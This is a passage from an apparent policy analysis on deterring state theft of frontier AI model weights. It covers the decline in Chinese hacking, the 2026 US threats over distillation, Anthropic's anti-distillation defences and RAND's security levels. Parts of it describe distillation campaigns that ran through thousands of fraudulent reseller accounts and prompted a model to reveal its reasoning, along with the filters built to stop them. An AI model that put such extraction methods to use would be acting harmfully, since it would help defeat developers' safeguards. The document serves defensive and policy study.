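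The monthly figures probably count a break-in in every month that it lasted. FireEye identified 262 break-ins over the whole period, and four months at 70 would exceed that total if each break-in counted once. The monthly figure can therefore fall because hackers break in less often or because defenders remove them sooner. For example, if hackers enter ten networks a month and stay in each for seven months, 70 break-ins are active at any time. Removing the hackers after two months would cut the figure to 20, even if they broke in as often as before. Quicker removal can't explain the whole fall, because ten new break-ins a month would never produce a figure below five, but the number of new break-ins may have fallen by less than 90%.

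FireEye's counts for the last few months may also be too low. The national security blog emptywheel pointed out that they might rise later, as companies called the firm in to deal with hacks that had started months or years earlier. This affects 2016 much more than 2014, so it casts little doubt on when the decline began.

### What caused the fall

The order of events rules out some explanations.

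| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces a campaign against corrupt officials |
| February 2013 | The security firm Mandiant, later part of FireEye, publicly blames a PLA unit for years of corporate theft |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five officers from that unit |
| Mid-2014 | The number of known break-ins begins to fall |
| Summer 2015 | The United States threatens sanctions, and the number falls fastest |
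| September 2015 | Obama and Xi reach their agreement |
| December 2015 | China reorganises its military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force |

The fall began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The timing of the indictments fits much better. In Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited the indictments, the threat of sanctions, and the embarrassment caused by Mandiant's 2013 report. Mandia had founded Mandiant, so he was partly crediting his own work.

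Xi was also taking firmer control of China's hackers during these years. FireEye thought his reforms gave officials fewer chances to use the state's hacking resources without permission. Mike Oppenheim, a manager at the firm, told FCW that merging the PLA's cyber units may have caused an "administrative lull". The formal reorganisation came about 18 months after the decline began, but units may have slowed while they prepared for it.

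An administrative lull should have reduced Chinese hacking everywhere, whereas American threats should have protected mainly American companies. The evidence partly supports both explanations. FireEye saw an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, which suggests a cause inside China. Yet security firms also saw Chinese groups spying more on political and military targets in Russia, the Middle East, Japan and South Korea. Fortune reported that one group, APT15, appeared to stop attacking American energy companies and turn to Russian government targets. A military would find it hard to start new campaigns during a disruptive merger, so the shift away from American companies was probably deliberate.

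The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for a change it had already planned, shifting espionage from the PLA, whose hacking was relatively easy to detect, to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security. If investigators originally found 60% of break-ins, 60 known break-ins would mean 100 real ones. Ten known break-ins would later mean about 17 real ones if investigators still found 60%, but 100 if they found only 10%.

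The penalties probably contributed to the fall, given the timing and the move to other countries, but nobody can say how much. They more clearly affected what China was willing to say. China first responded to the indictments by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, and it had always rejected the American distinction between commercial and other spying. Nye notes that Xi accepted the distinction in 2015 under threat of sanctions, but says only that China "perhaps" changed its behaviour as well.

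### The thefts resume

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the 2015 agreement. He described a resurgence in hacking over the previous year, Bloomberg reported. But he also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post. He had access to classified intelligence and was accusing China at the time, so this concession is good evidence that the fall was partly real.

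Segal and Laskai's first explanation is that Beijing only wanted to stop getting caught. If so, the threat of sanctions changed its methods and lowered *a*, the chance that a victim identifies the thief, which would make later thefts harder to punish. Their other explanation is that China held back while it valued good relations with Washington, and stopped holding back once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment anyway. In that case, the threat worked for as long as China could avoid the penalty by behaving well.

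Even a temporary pause could be useful against model theft. An aircraft design stays valuable for decades, so a thief who waits three years loses little. In April 2026, Lohn estimated that Chinese AI models were about half a year behind the American leaders. Developers replace their best models often enough that a thief who waited three years would miss several.

USTR, the US trade agency, reviewed the tariffs in 2024 and concluded that they had encouraged China to drop some of its methods of acquiring foreign technology, but that China had become more aggressive in others, particularly hacking. Penalties for the visible methods may have made the hidden ones more attractive. However, USTR was judging its own tariffs, and it could not observe how much China would have hacked without them.

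By 2026 few people expected China to hold back on principle. Lohn told the congressional commission that he remembered optimism around the Obama-Xi meeting and now heard less of it. In his view, the Chinese leadership treats hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology, alongside buying data and recruiting experts. This is an expert's impression, but it fits what US officials had been saying since 2018.

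### Russia after SolarWinds

In April 2021 the Biden administration formally blamed the SolarWinds breach on the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The administration expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new bonds directly from the Russian state. The package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, so only part of it was a penalty for spying.

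The SVR's hackers carried on. In August 2023 Microsoft said that the group behind the SolarWinds hack was using the company's conferencing platforms to get into government accounts, according to The Washington Times (2024). That November the group entered Microsoft's own email system and read the messages of senior executives and security and legal staff. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion until 12 January 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

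According to Microsoft's investigation, quoted by TechTarget, the hackers were at first looking for what the company knew about them. That information could help the SVR avoid identification in future, so spying can itself weaken the threat of punishment.

Microsoft first said there was no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code or AI systems, as CyberScoop reported. By March the company knew the hackers had used stolen data to get into some of its source-code repositories, and it was still trying to remove them, according to Fortune (2024). An AI laboratory's first account of a break-in could be just as incomplete, and a government that acted on it might choose too light a penalty.

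The later intrusions show that the 2021 penalties did not stop the SVR, though it might have hacked even more without them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also made the effect of those penalties harder to judge. Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions over the war, so by the time the SVR broke into Microsoft, Russia had little left to lose by hacking an American company.

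### Whether commercial theft is easier to deter

Threats probably work better against commercial theft than against political spying. A government can compare the monetary value of a stolen product design with the cost of sanctions, but it may risk almost any punishment to learn what a rival's leaders plan to do in a crisis. Washington can also punish commercial theft without condemning its own spies, since it says they don't steal for companies. When a state is punished for political spying, other intelligence agencies learn mainly that it was caught doing what they do too.

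China's restraint after 2014 and Russia's lack of it seem to confirm that commercial theft is easier to deter than political spying. But China also sold far more to the United States than Russia did and had more to lose from sanctions. China's own record is more informative. Over the same two years, Chinese groups stole less from American companies and spied more on foreign governments and armed forces. This also fits the idea, although most of the extra political spying took place outside the United States, where American threats hardly applied.

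The 2015 agreement was weakest for information with both commercial and political uses. FireEye describes a grey area of data, such as navigation technology, that could serve a country's armed forces and its companies equally well. Investigators often can't tell which purpose a theft serves unless they learn what happens to the data afterwards. A specialist made the same point to The Cipher Brief about Japanese and South Korean conglomerates, many of whose products have military applications.

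Some of the hacking that continued after the agreement was aimed at dual-use technology, even though the total number of break-ins had fallen sharply. One Chinese group had entered an American technology company in August 2015, and by March 2016 it was collecting data there about navigation software, apparently to send it out. Another returned to a software company it had first breached in 2012 and looked at files on a navigation project. A third prepared to take a European consultancy's files on technology used in American military projects. FireEye did not see the second group take any data on that visit, and the other two may have stopped at the preparations.

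A frontier model also belongs in this category, and Lohn thinks China has both commercial and military motives for stealing one. The 2015 episode gives some reason to hope that the threat of punishment would deter theft if the commercial motive dominates, but the thefts that continued after the agreement are the better precedent if the military motive does.

China's hacking groups also do not all respond to the same orders. FireEye doubted that the state directed or supported all 72 groups equally. One group kept using the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, while another switched from American organisations to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. A penalty aimed at the government may not deter a contractor that steals a model on its own initiative in the hope of selling it.

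### Prosecuting the people who steal

Courts can also punish the thief personally. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. For the espionage charges, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign state or its agents, but not that Beijing had ordered it.

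American police could easily arrest Ding, and he hoped to profit from his own companies in China. The person who stood to gain from the thefts was therefore also the one who faced punishment, as with an ordinary thief. Ding's conviction may well discourage other engineers from similar thefts, though it came more than two years after his.

A state that recruits an employee keeps the stolen files even if the employee goes to prison. Suppose an engineer would pay $10 million to avoid prison and sees a 30% chance of getting caught. The engineer would want at least $3 million to take that risk. If more prosecutions raised the chance to 60%, the minimum would rise to $6 million. The extra $3 million would hardly matter to a state that expects the stolen model to be worth $1 billion. In the deterrence condition, prosecuting the employee adds a little to *c*, the cost of the operation, and nothing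 to *L*, the penalty the state would suffer.

Prosecutions can still make recruitment harder. Some employees who might take a small risk would refuse a large one however much they were offered, and a recruiter can't easily tell who will refuse or report the approach. Few employees handle a model's weights directly, so after a few refusals a recruiter may have nobody left to ask.

Hackers abroad have much less to fear. Segal and Laskai see little chance that indicted hackers will ever stand trial unless they travel or are lured to a country that will extradite them. This happens occasionally. Belgium arrested Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who ran the campaign against aviation companies, and extradited him to the United States in 2018. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 over the theft of American military aircraft designs. But a hacker in China can avoid the risk by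 staying there. For this reason, The Cipher Brief's *The Myth of Cyber Deterrence* doubts that heavy sentences deter the most serious hackers. It calls naming and shaming a "toss up".

The 2014 indictments may still have influenced Beijing, even though none of the five officers went to prison. They showed that American investigators could identify individual officers in a military unit, and they suggested that harsher measures might follow. An indictment can therefore raise a state's estimate of *a* even when nobody is likely to be punished.

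### Certainty and severity

In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that a high chance of punishment discourages crime more than a harsh punishment does. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents crime.

The deterrence condition does not predict this result, because the expected penalty is *arL*, so doubling the chance of a penalty should have the same effect as doubling its size. People behave differently partly because they care less about the distant future. Suppose a burglar gives each year of his life 10% less weight than the year before. To him, a 20-year sentence is only about 35% worse than a 10-year sentence, but doubling his chance of going to prison doubles the expected penalty.

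If states behave the same way, a modest penalty that follows almost every theft would deter them better than a severe one that is rarely imposed. A government would then do better to improve attribution and punish consistently than to threaten larger sanctions.

States differ from burglars, though. Police arrest thousands of people a year, so criminals can learn the odds from their own experience and their friends'. A would-be thief of frontier weights has no such record to learn from. States also have bargaining power that burglars lack. The United States reportedly held back sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade deal with China. Studies of the certainty of punishment also often capture the effect of denial, because police patrols prevent some burglaries just by being in the street.

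China's behaviour in 2014 and 2015 does not fit the criminologists' finding very neatly either. FireEye knew of 182 Chinese break-ins at American organisations, but its list of American responses includes only two prosecutions. The chance that any single break-in would lead to a penalty was tiny. Beijing sent a negotiator when Washington seemed ready to impose one large penalty within weeks and China could still avoid it. Certainty mattered in that case too, but it was certainty about a particular, imminent threat.

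This threat was also meant to make China stop something it was already doing. Deterring a first theft of frontier weights is different, because the thief might need to succeed only once, before a summit or sanctions could make it take the threat seriously.

### Thefts that never happened

Nobody can count the thefts that a threat has prevented. Suppose a state considers 100 thefts a year and fear of sanctions dissuades it from 40 of them. The 40 abandoned plans leave no trace on anyone's network, so investigators will find at most 60 thefts and may conclude that sanctions don't work.

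A drop in hacking is just as hard to interpret. Nye recounts that eight days before the 2016 US presidential election, the United States reportedly warned Russia about its hacking over a special hotline. The hacking seemed to slow down, and the Obama administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved most of what they wanted. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know what Russia would have done without the warning, and any evidence of that is in Russian government files.

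Governments also choose whom to punish and when, which can make punishment look either less or more effective than it is. They tend to punish the most persistent offenders, who are the hardest to deter, so penalties look less effective. They also tend to act when hacking is unusually bad and likely to decline anyway, which makes penalties look more effective. The United States indicted the PLA officers a month after FireEye's count had passed 70. The count might have fallen somewhat without the indictments, but a return to normal would have brought it down only to near the earlier figure of 60, and it fell to fewer than five.

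A narrow threat would be easier to evaluate than a broad one. If Washington threatened penalties only for stealing model weights, and a state took the threat seriously, its attempts to steal weights should fall relative to its attempts to steal the same companies' other files. A general lull in Chinese hacking would reduce both. The laboratories could make this comparison themselves, but only if they could tell what an intruder was looking for. Someone who wants the weights may begin with the same deceptive email as someone who wants the customer list, and a laboratory with good defences will often remove the intruder before learning which one they were after.

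## The 2026 threats over model distillation

In 2026, American officials threatened to punish Chinese companies for distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation doesn't require breaking into a laboratory, but the dispute is the closest thing to a real test of whether threats can stop a rival from copying American AI. By the start of December, the United States had apparently not penalised any company for distillation. The only large recorded fall in copying followed a change in Anthropic's own defences.

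| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models |
| 22 April | A House committee approves the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act |
| 23 April | The White House issues a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4 |
| 21 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raises the possibility of sanctions, after Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
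| September | Anthropic reports far more distillation, and Beijing warns of countermeasures |
| 12 October | Anthropic says new defences have cut the copying by 90% to 99% |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad |

### The campaigns

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the three laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A weaker model can learn more easily from this reasoning than from the answer alone.

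Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers that ran many fake accounts. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller opened another. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many of them.

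Anthropic still identified the laboratories with what it called high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The chance that the victim identifies the thief, *a* in the deterrence condition, was therefore high by the standards of espionage. Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for this, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

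In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That is about 12 times the February figure, but copying may have grown much less, because Anthropic may have counted over a longer period and had probably become better at detecting it. Even so, a sharp fall after the April threats seems unlikely. Anthropic named Moonshot in both February and September, which suggests that public accusation alone did not make it stop.

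### From accusation to threat

The government's first formal response mostly concerned defence. In NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. On punishment, he promised only to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable, which did not commit the administration to any specific action. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats the next day to warn other governments about the three laboratories, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

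Bessent went further in July, saying that the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies had distilled their models from American ones and that sanctions were possible, according to TechNews' *控中國竊取 AI 模型，貝森特：美擬調查且可能制裁* (2026). The threat was somewhat credible because his department administers most American financial sanctions. But promising an investigation was also a small step back, since Kratsios had claimed three months earlier that the government already had the information. Investigators may have needed new evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had just come out. The United States later accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model's abilities for K3, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

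### What the Act would require and permit

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. As introduced, the bill would give the secretary of state 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, those that had supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts, and any government agency that had helped. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress 30 days later and update them every year for three years. The State Department would publish the offenders' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

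The bill is much less demanding about penalties. Within 210 days, an interagency committee would have to vote on whether to put certain offenders on the Entity List, but it could vote no. The president "may" freeze any offender's property in the United States or held by Americans, but would not have to.

The Entity List vote would cover only attacks that took place after the government finished its first assessment. This gives the laboratories a reason to stop, because one that stopped in time could avoid a vote over its earlier campaigns, although the Commerce Department could still list it under existing law. However, if the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have to vote by day 210, which would leave it only one month of conduct to consider.

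The process is also slow by industry standards. If the Act had become law on the day the committee approved it, the first vote would have been due on 18 November. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, so it could have collected its data, trained a model on it and released the model before the government decided anything.

### Whether the threat was clear

To deter distillation, Washington needed to specify clearly what conduct it would punish, name the companies it was warning, state the penalty and be willing to impose it.

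The bill applies very broadly. It treats training a model on another model's outputs without permission as an attack if the user evades access controls, uses false credentials or merely breaks terms of service that forbid it. Any foreign person who does this becomes an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A graduate student in Canada who trained a small chatbot on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could therefore qualify for the same sanctions as MiniMax.

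The Taipei news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) relays the objection that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A company that edited its terms could in effect change whom the government may punish. The report also says critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the attackers list, because the government might otherwise rely too heavily on what AI companies tell it. The bill would let those companies keep confidential information off the public website.

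The bill's definition of an attack is oddly narrow in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign developers buying logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The definition depends on how someone queried the model, so it might not cover a company that only bought the logs. It also fits the theft of weights poorly, despite the bill's title, because a hacker could copy the files without querying the model.

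In October, two other members of Congress proposed having NIST, the government's standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Lawmakers had therefore not settled on a definition six months after the committee vote. The lack of one mattered less for the main targets, because a laboratory that used thousands of fake accounts was very unlikely to think the US government approved.

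The US government was clearer about whom it was warning. The State Department's April message reportedly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and in September three US agencies publicly accused six China-based firms, so none of these firms could assume it had gone unnoticed.

However, Moonshot could not tell from the public statements what the penalty for another campaign would be, or what it would have to do to avoid punishment.

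### Whether Washington carried it out

The Act seems to have stalled. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not list it among the chip-export measures that could be added. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the Act and put the laboratories on the Entity List. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers, so the Act's two Republican sponsors may have to reintroduce it.

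The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November, but all were from Southeast Asia. The best known was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that officials suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips.

Just Security defends giving the president this much discretion, arguing that a threat gives leverage only if the president can delay the penalty, attach conditions to it or trade it for a promise to stop. This is a good argument about bargaining with a laboratory that is already distilling. But the same discretion lets the president withhold sanctions to protect a trade deal, and a laboratory that expects this has little to fear. If Congress made sanctions automatic, it could let the president waive them only after certifying that the laboratory had stopped distilling.

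Washington was more willing to adopt or propose measures against Chinese AI in general. The November rule requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with advanced computing power in data centres outside the United States, above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times, Moonshot expects its six-month gap between major models to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That loss could hurt more than being put on the Entity List. But like the older chip controls, the rule applies whether or not a company distils, so it gives companies no reason to stop distilling.

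Proposed bans on buying Chinese models have the same weakness. According to Zhou, a section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and the laboratories that Anthropic accused in February. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two House committee chairs recommended a ban across federal systems. The chairs repeated the accusation of distillation but worried mainly that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese AI.

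These measures also use up leverage. Just Security's earlier plan to cut the three laboratories off from American cloud companies would have been a stronger threat when the laboratories could still easily rent advanced chips elsewhere.

### The replies from China

Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't directly answer the accusation, because a laboratory can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers. But the public evidence doesn't show how much distillation has helped Moonshot. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders do not know how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

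Beijing also rejected the accusations, and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to "contain" Chinese developers. The warning was as vague as Bessent's, since it didn't specify what would count as containment or how China would respond. It may have been more credible, because the United States depends on Chinese rare earths. But fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the laboratories escaped sanctions, because Washington restricted their access to computing power two months after the warning, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to China had increased the pressure in Congress.

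American companies can also be accused of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on pirated books and articles scraped from the web. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need fake accounts to use it. But training on K2.5's output still makes it difficult for Washington to argue that learning from a competitor's model is wrong in itself.

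### Punishing the fraud instead

The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk has proposed punishing the fraud rather than distillation itself. The experts in 何's report want a similar definition, which would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. It would spare researchers and companies that distil models with permission, and would have spared the Canadian student if she had used her own name. Washington could also apply the rule to American companies without embarrassment, and fake accounts are easier to prove than the origin of a model's abilities.

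Such a rule would also apply to resellers. The House bill covers foreign companies that knowingly sell access to people an AI company has blocked because of their location, with an exception for services that only help people in China reach the open internet. Punishing a few large resellers might raise the price of fake accounts for every distiller. Some resellers operate outside China, though, and Just Security notes that Washington would need other governments' help to act against them.

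The weakness of the idea is that distillers could switch to methods that involve no fraud, such as buying conversation logs. The switch would make distillation more expensive and give distillers less control over the questions, but it would not protect the original model's value if enough people were willing to sell their logs.

### Sanctions as a cost of doing business

A laboratory might accept sanctions if distillation saves it more than they cost. Suppose distillation saves it $100 million per model, it releases two models a year, and being on the Entity List costs it $60 million a year. It would then gain $140 million a year by distilling, even if Washington were certain to punish it.

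A permanent listing would deter even less, because the laboratory would pay the $60 million whether or not it stopped distilling. The government could offer to remove the laboratory from the list once it stopped, but a penalty smaller than the gain would still not be enough to deter it.

Z.AI's record suggests that these worries are realistic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic accused the company of trying to distil Claude's abilities while developing GLM-5.3. Threatening to add Z.AI to the Entity List would have been pointless, because it had been on the list since January 2025, but the threat of heavier sanctions might still have worried it.

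### What reduced the copying

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic had concentrated on the transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. KultureGeek describes three changes:

- New accounts that connect their own software to Anthropic's latest models can no longer edit certain parts of an earlier conversation, and older models with weaker protection can't read the newer models' reasoning.
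- Two automatic filters look for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic says that they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Anthropic links accounts by their wording, timing and payment methods, and sometimes bans a whole network within two hours. Since 24 September, it has also charged for some requests that it blocks.

In the deterrence condition, *sV* < *c* + *arL*, the first two changes lower *s*, the distiller's chance of success, and charging for blocked requests raises *c*, the cost of trying. To make these changes, Anthropic turned away business worth trillions of tokens, the word fragments by which it bills customers. The filters will also block some legitimate requests. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would block 1,000 of every million.

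Anthropic measured the fall on its own platform, and no outsider has audited it. The timing still makes the defences a likelier explanation than the threats. The restriction on editing conversations applies to accounts created since 31 August, and Anthropic reported the fall six weeks later, whereas months of threats had produced no visible decline. The agencies' accusations in September may have contributed a little, but they would have worked by persuading distillers to stop trying, and Anthropic was still banning tens of thousands of accounts.

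Much of the copying may have moved to other companies' models. The Business Times cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot, who said the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become too difficult to distil. If a distiller lost 95% of what it used to take from Anthropic but replaced 60% of the original amount elsewhere, its total would fall by only 35%. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, but they may be afraid to share what they know about distillers. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what American AI companies shared with each other.

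The defences seem to have delayed the distillers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the end of the month, partly because of the safeguards, according to another of the newspaper's unnamed sources. Instead, it released GLM-5.4, built on a smaller existing model. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that distillation was worth a good deal to both companies.

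Good defences may have made punishment less likely. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own measures could reduce the need for the government to step in. If officials generally think this way, hardening a target lowers *r*, the chance that a penalty follows. Hardening also helps a threat by reducing the gain that the penalty has to outweigh, but the lower *r* partly offsets this benefit.

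### How far the lesson applies to stolen weights

Washington never imposed the sanctions it threatened, so the dispute can't show whether they would have worked. But the United States was slow to punish companies it had identified and publicly accused of copying American AI. It may hesitate even more when the culprit is an intelligence service and the evidence is secret.

The government would also have better grounds to act against the theft of weights than against distillation. Distillers use the same service as ordinary customers, the legality of what they do is disputed, and they get only an imitation of the model. A president who did little about distillation might therefore still respond to the theft of a frontier model, and a foreign government would be unwise to treat the two as equivalent.

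The companies' success against distillation is no more reliable as a guide to weight theft. A distiller has to request data repeatedly, and every request passes through the developer's own computers, where filters can block it. Blocking 90% of the requests leaves the distiller with a much worse copy, but a thief needs to steal the weights only once.

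## Can laboratories be made hard enough to discourage a state?

The leading AI laboratories can probably stop most criminals from stealing their model weights, but probably not a major intelligence service that makes the theft a top priority. No laboratory has yet shown that it could stop such a service. Engineers have drafted plans for a laboratory designed to do so, which would make theft much harder but would also slow research.

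### RAND's five security levels

Most people who discuss the subject use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. These range from guessing a password to sending in soldiers, and include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before the laboratory receives it, and picking up the faint signals that computers give off. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

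RAND sorts attackers into five classes and gives each class a matching security level. The fourth class covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations those countries care about most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top level, compares such an operation to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, over several years and with up to $1 billion.

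| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, access logs, multi-factor authentication | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted ways of using the weights, insider-threat programme, elite teams that simulate attacks | 2 |
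| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

An intruder with a 30% chance of getting past each layer of security would get past two layers 9% of the time, four layers about 0.8% of the time, and eight less than 0.01% of the time. But this calculation assumes the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off five of the eight, a thief who recruits that administrator has only three left to beat.

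RAND thought most laboratories could take the most urgent steps within about a year, such as gathering all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems. The measures needed against the most capable states might take about five years. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Even SL5 requires only a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations.

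### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment written shortly before the summer of 2026, estimates that frontier AI companies broadly meet SL3. This is an analyst's judgment, not an audit, but it fits what the companies have published. In 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for sensitive actions, and control over the software on employees' computers. It said these measures were meant to protect against thieves who do not work for a state.

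Anthropic has since adopted at least one SL4 measure, which blocks any program not on an approved list. It enforces its limits on outgoing data in the network, whereas SL4 would build them into hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published fewer details.

Many AI companies promise to protect their weights, but few promise to protect them from states. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies. An earlier comparison, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, identified only Anthropic as saying it wanted to protect its weights from states. At the time, Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, and OpenAI had not yet written its higher standard.

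Anthropic became more cautious when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of the announcement, it said it might be unable to meet its higher security requirements alone and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not possible. In the October version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. The model a state would most want to steal could therefore exist before Anthropic finishes the improvements.

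Several lapses in 2026 were far more basic than anything in the higher levels. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that in March researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public web addresses. The company also accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April it learned that contractors at outside data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then it had lasted several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

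None of these incidents exposed any weights, which Anthropic guards more closely than its website. But a spy could use such mistakes as a first step. Lohn points out that AI companies are young, have little experience with sophisticated espionage, and often make money by giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

### Fewer people and closer supervision

A foreign agency could bribe, blackmail or impersonate any employee who can copy the weights. If 500 employees have access and each has an independent 1% chance of helping a thief, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. With 20 employees, it falls to 18%. If copying also required two of those 20 to approve it, the thief would need two accomplices, and the chance of having them would be about 1.7%.

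Some of RAND's experts insisted that a laboratory could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to perhaps a few dozen, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A partial solution is to let researchers run and study a model through software that does not let them copy it, so that many more people could work with it safely.

Insider-threat programmes try to identify disloyal employees before they do damage. Thiergart and colleagues would sort staff into five levels, with more background checks and monitoring at each higher level. People with the most access would sit for interviews, as would their references, and accept restrictions after leaving the company. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well enough without government help. A company can't normally see what an intelligence agency knows about a job applicant.

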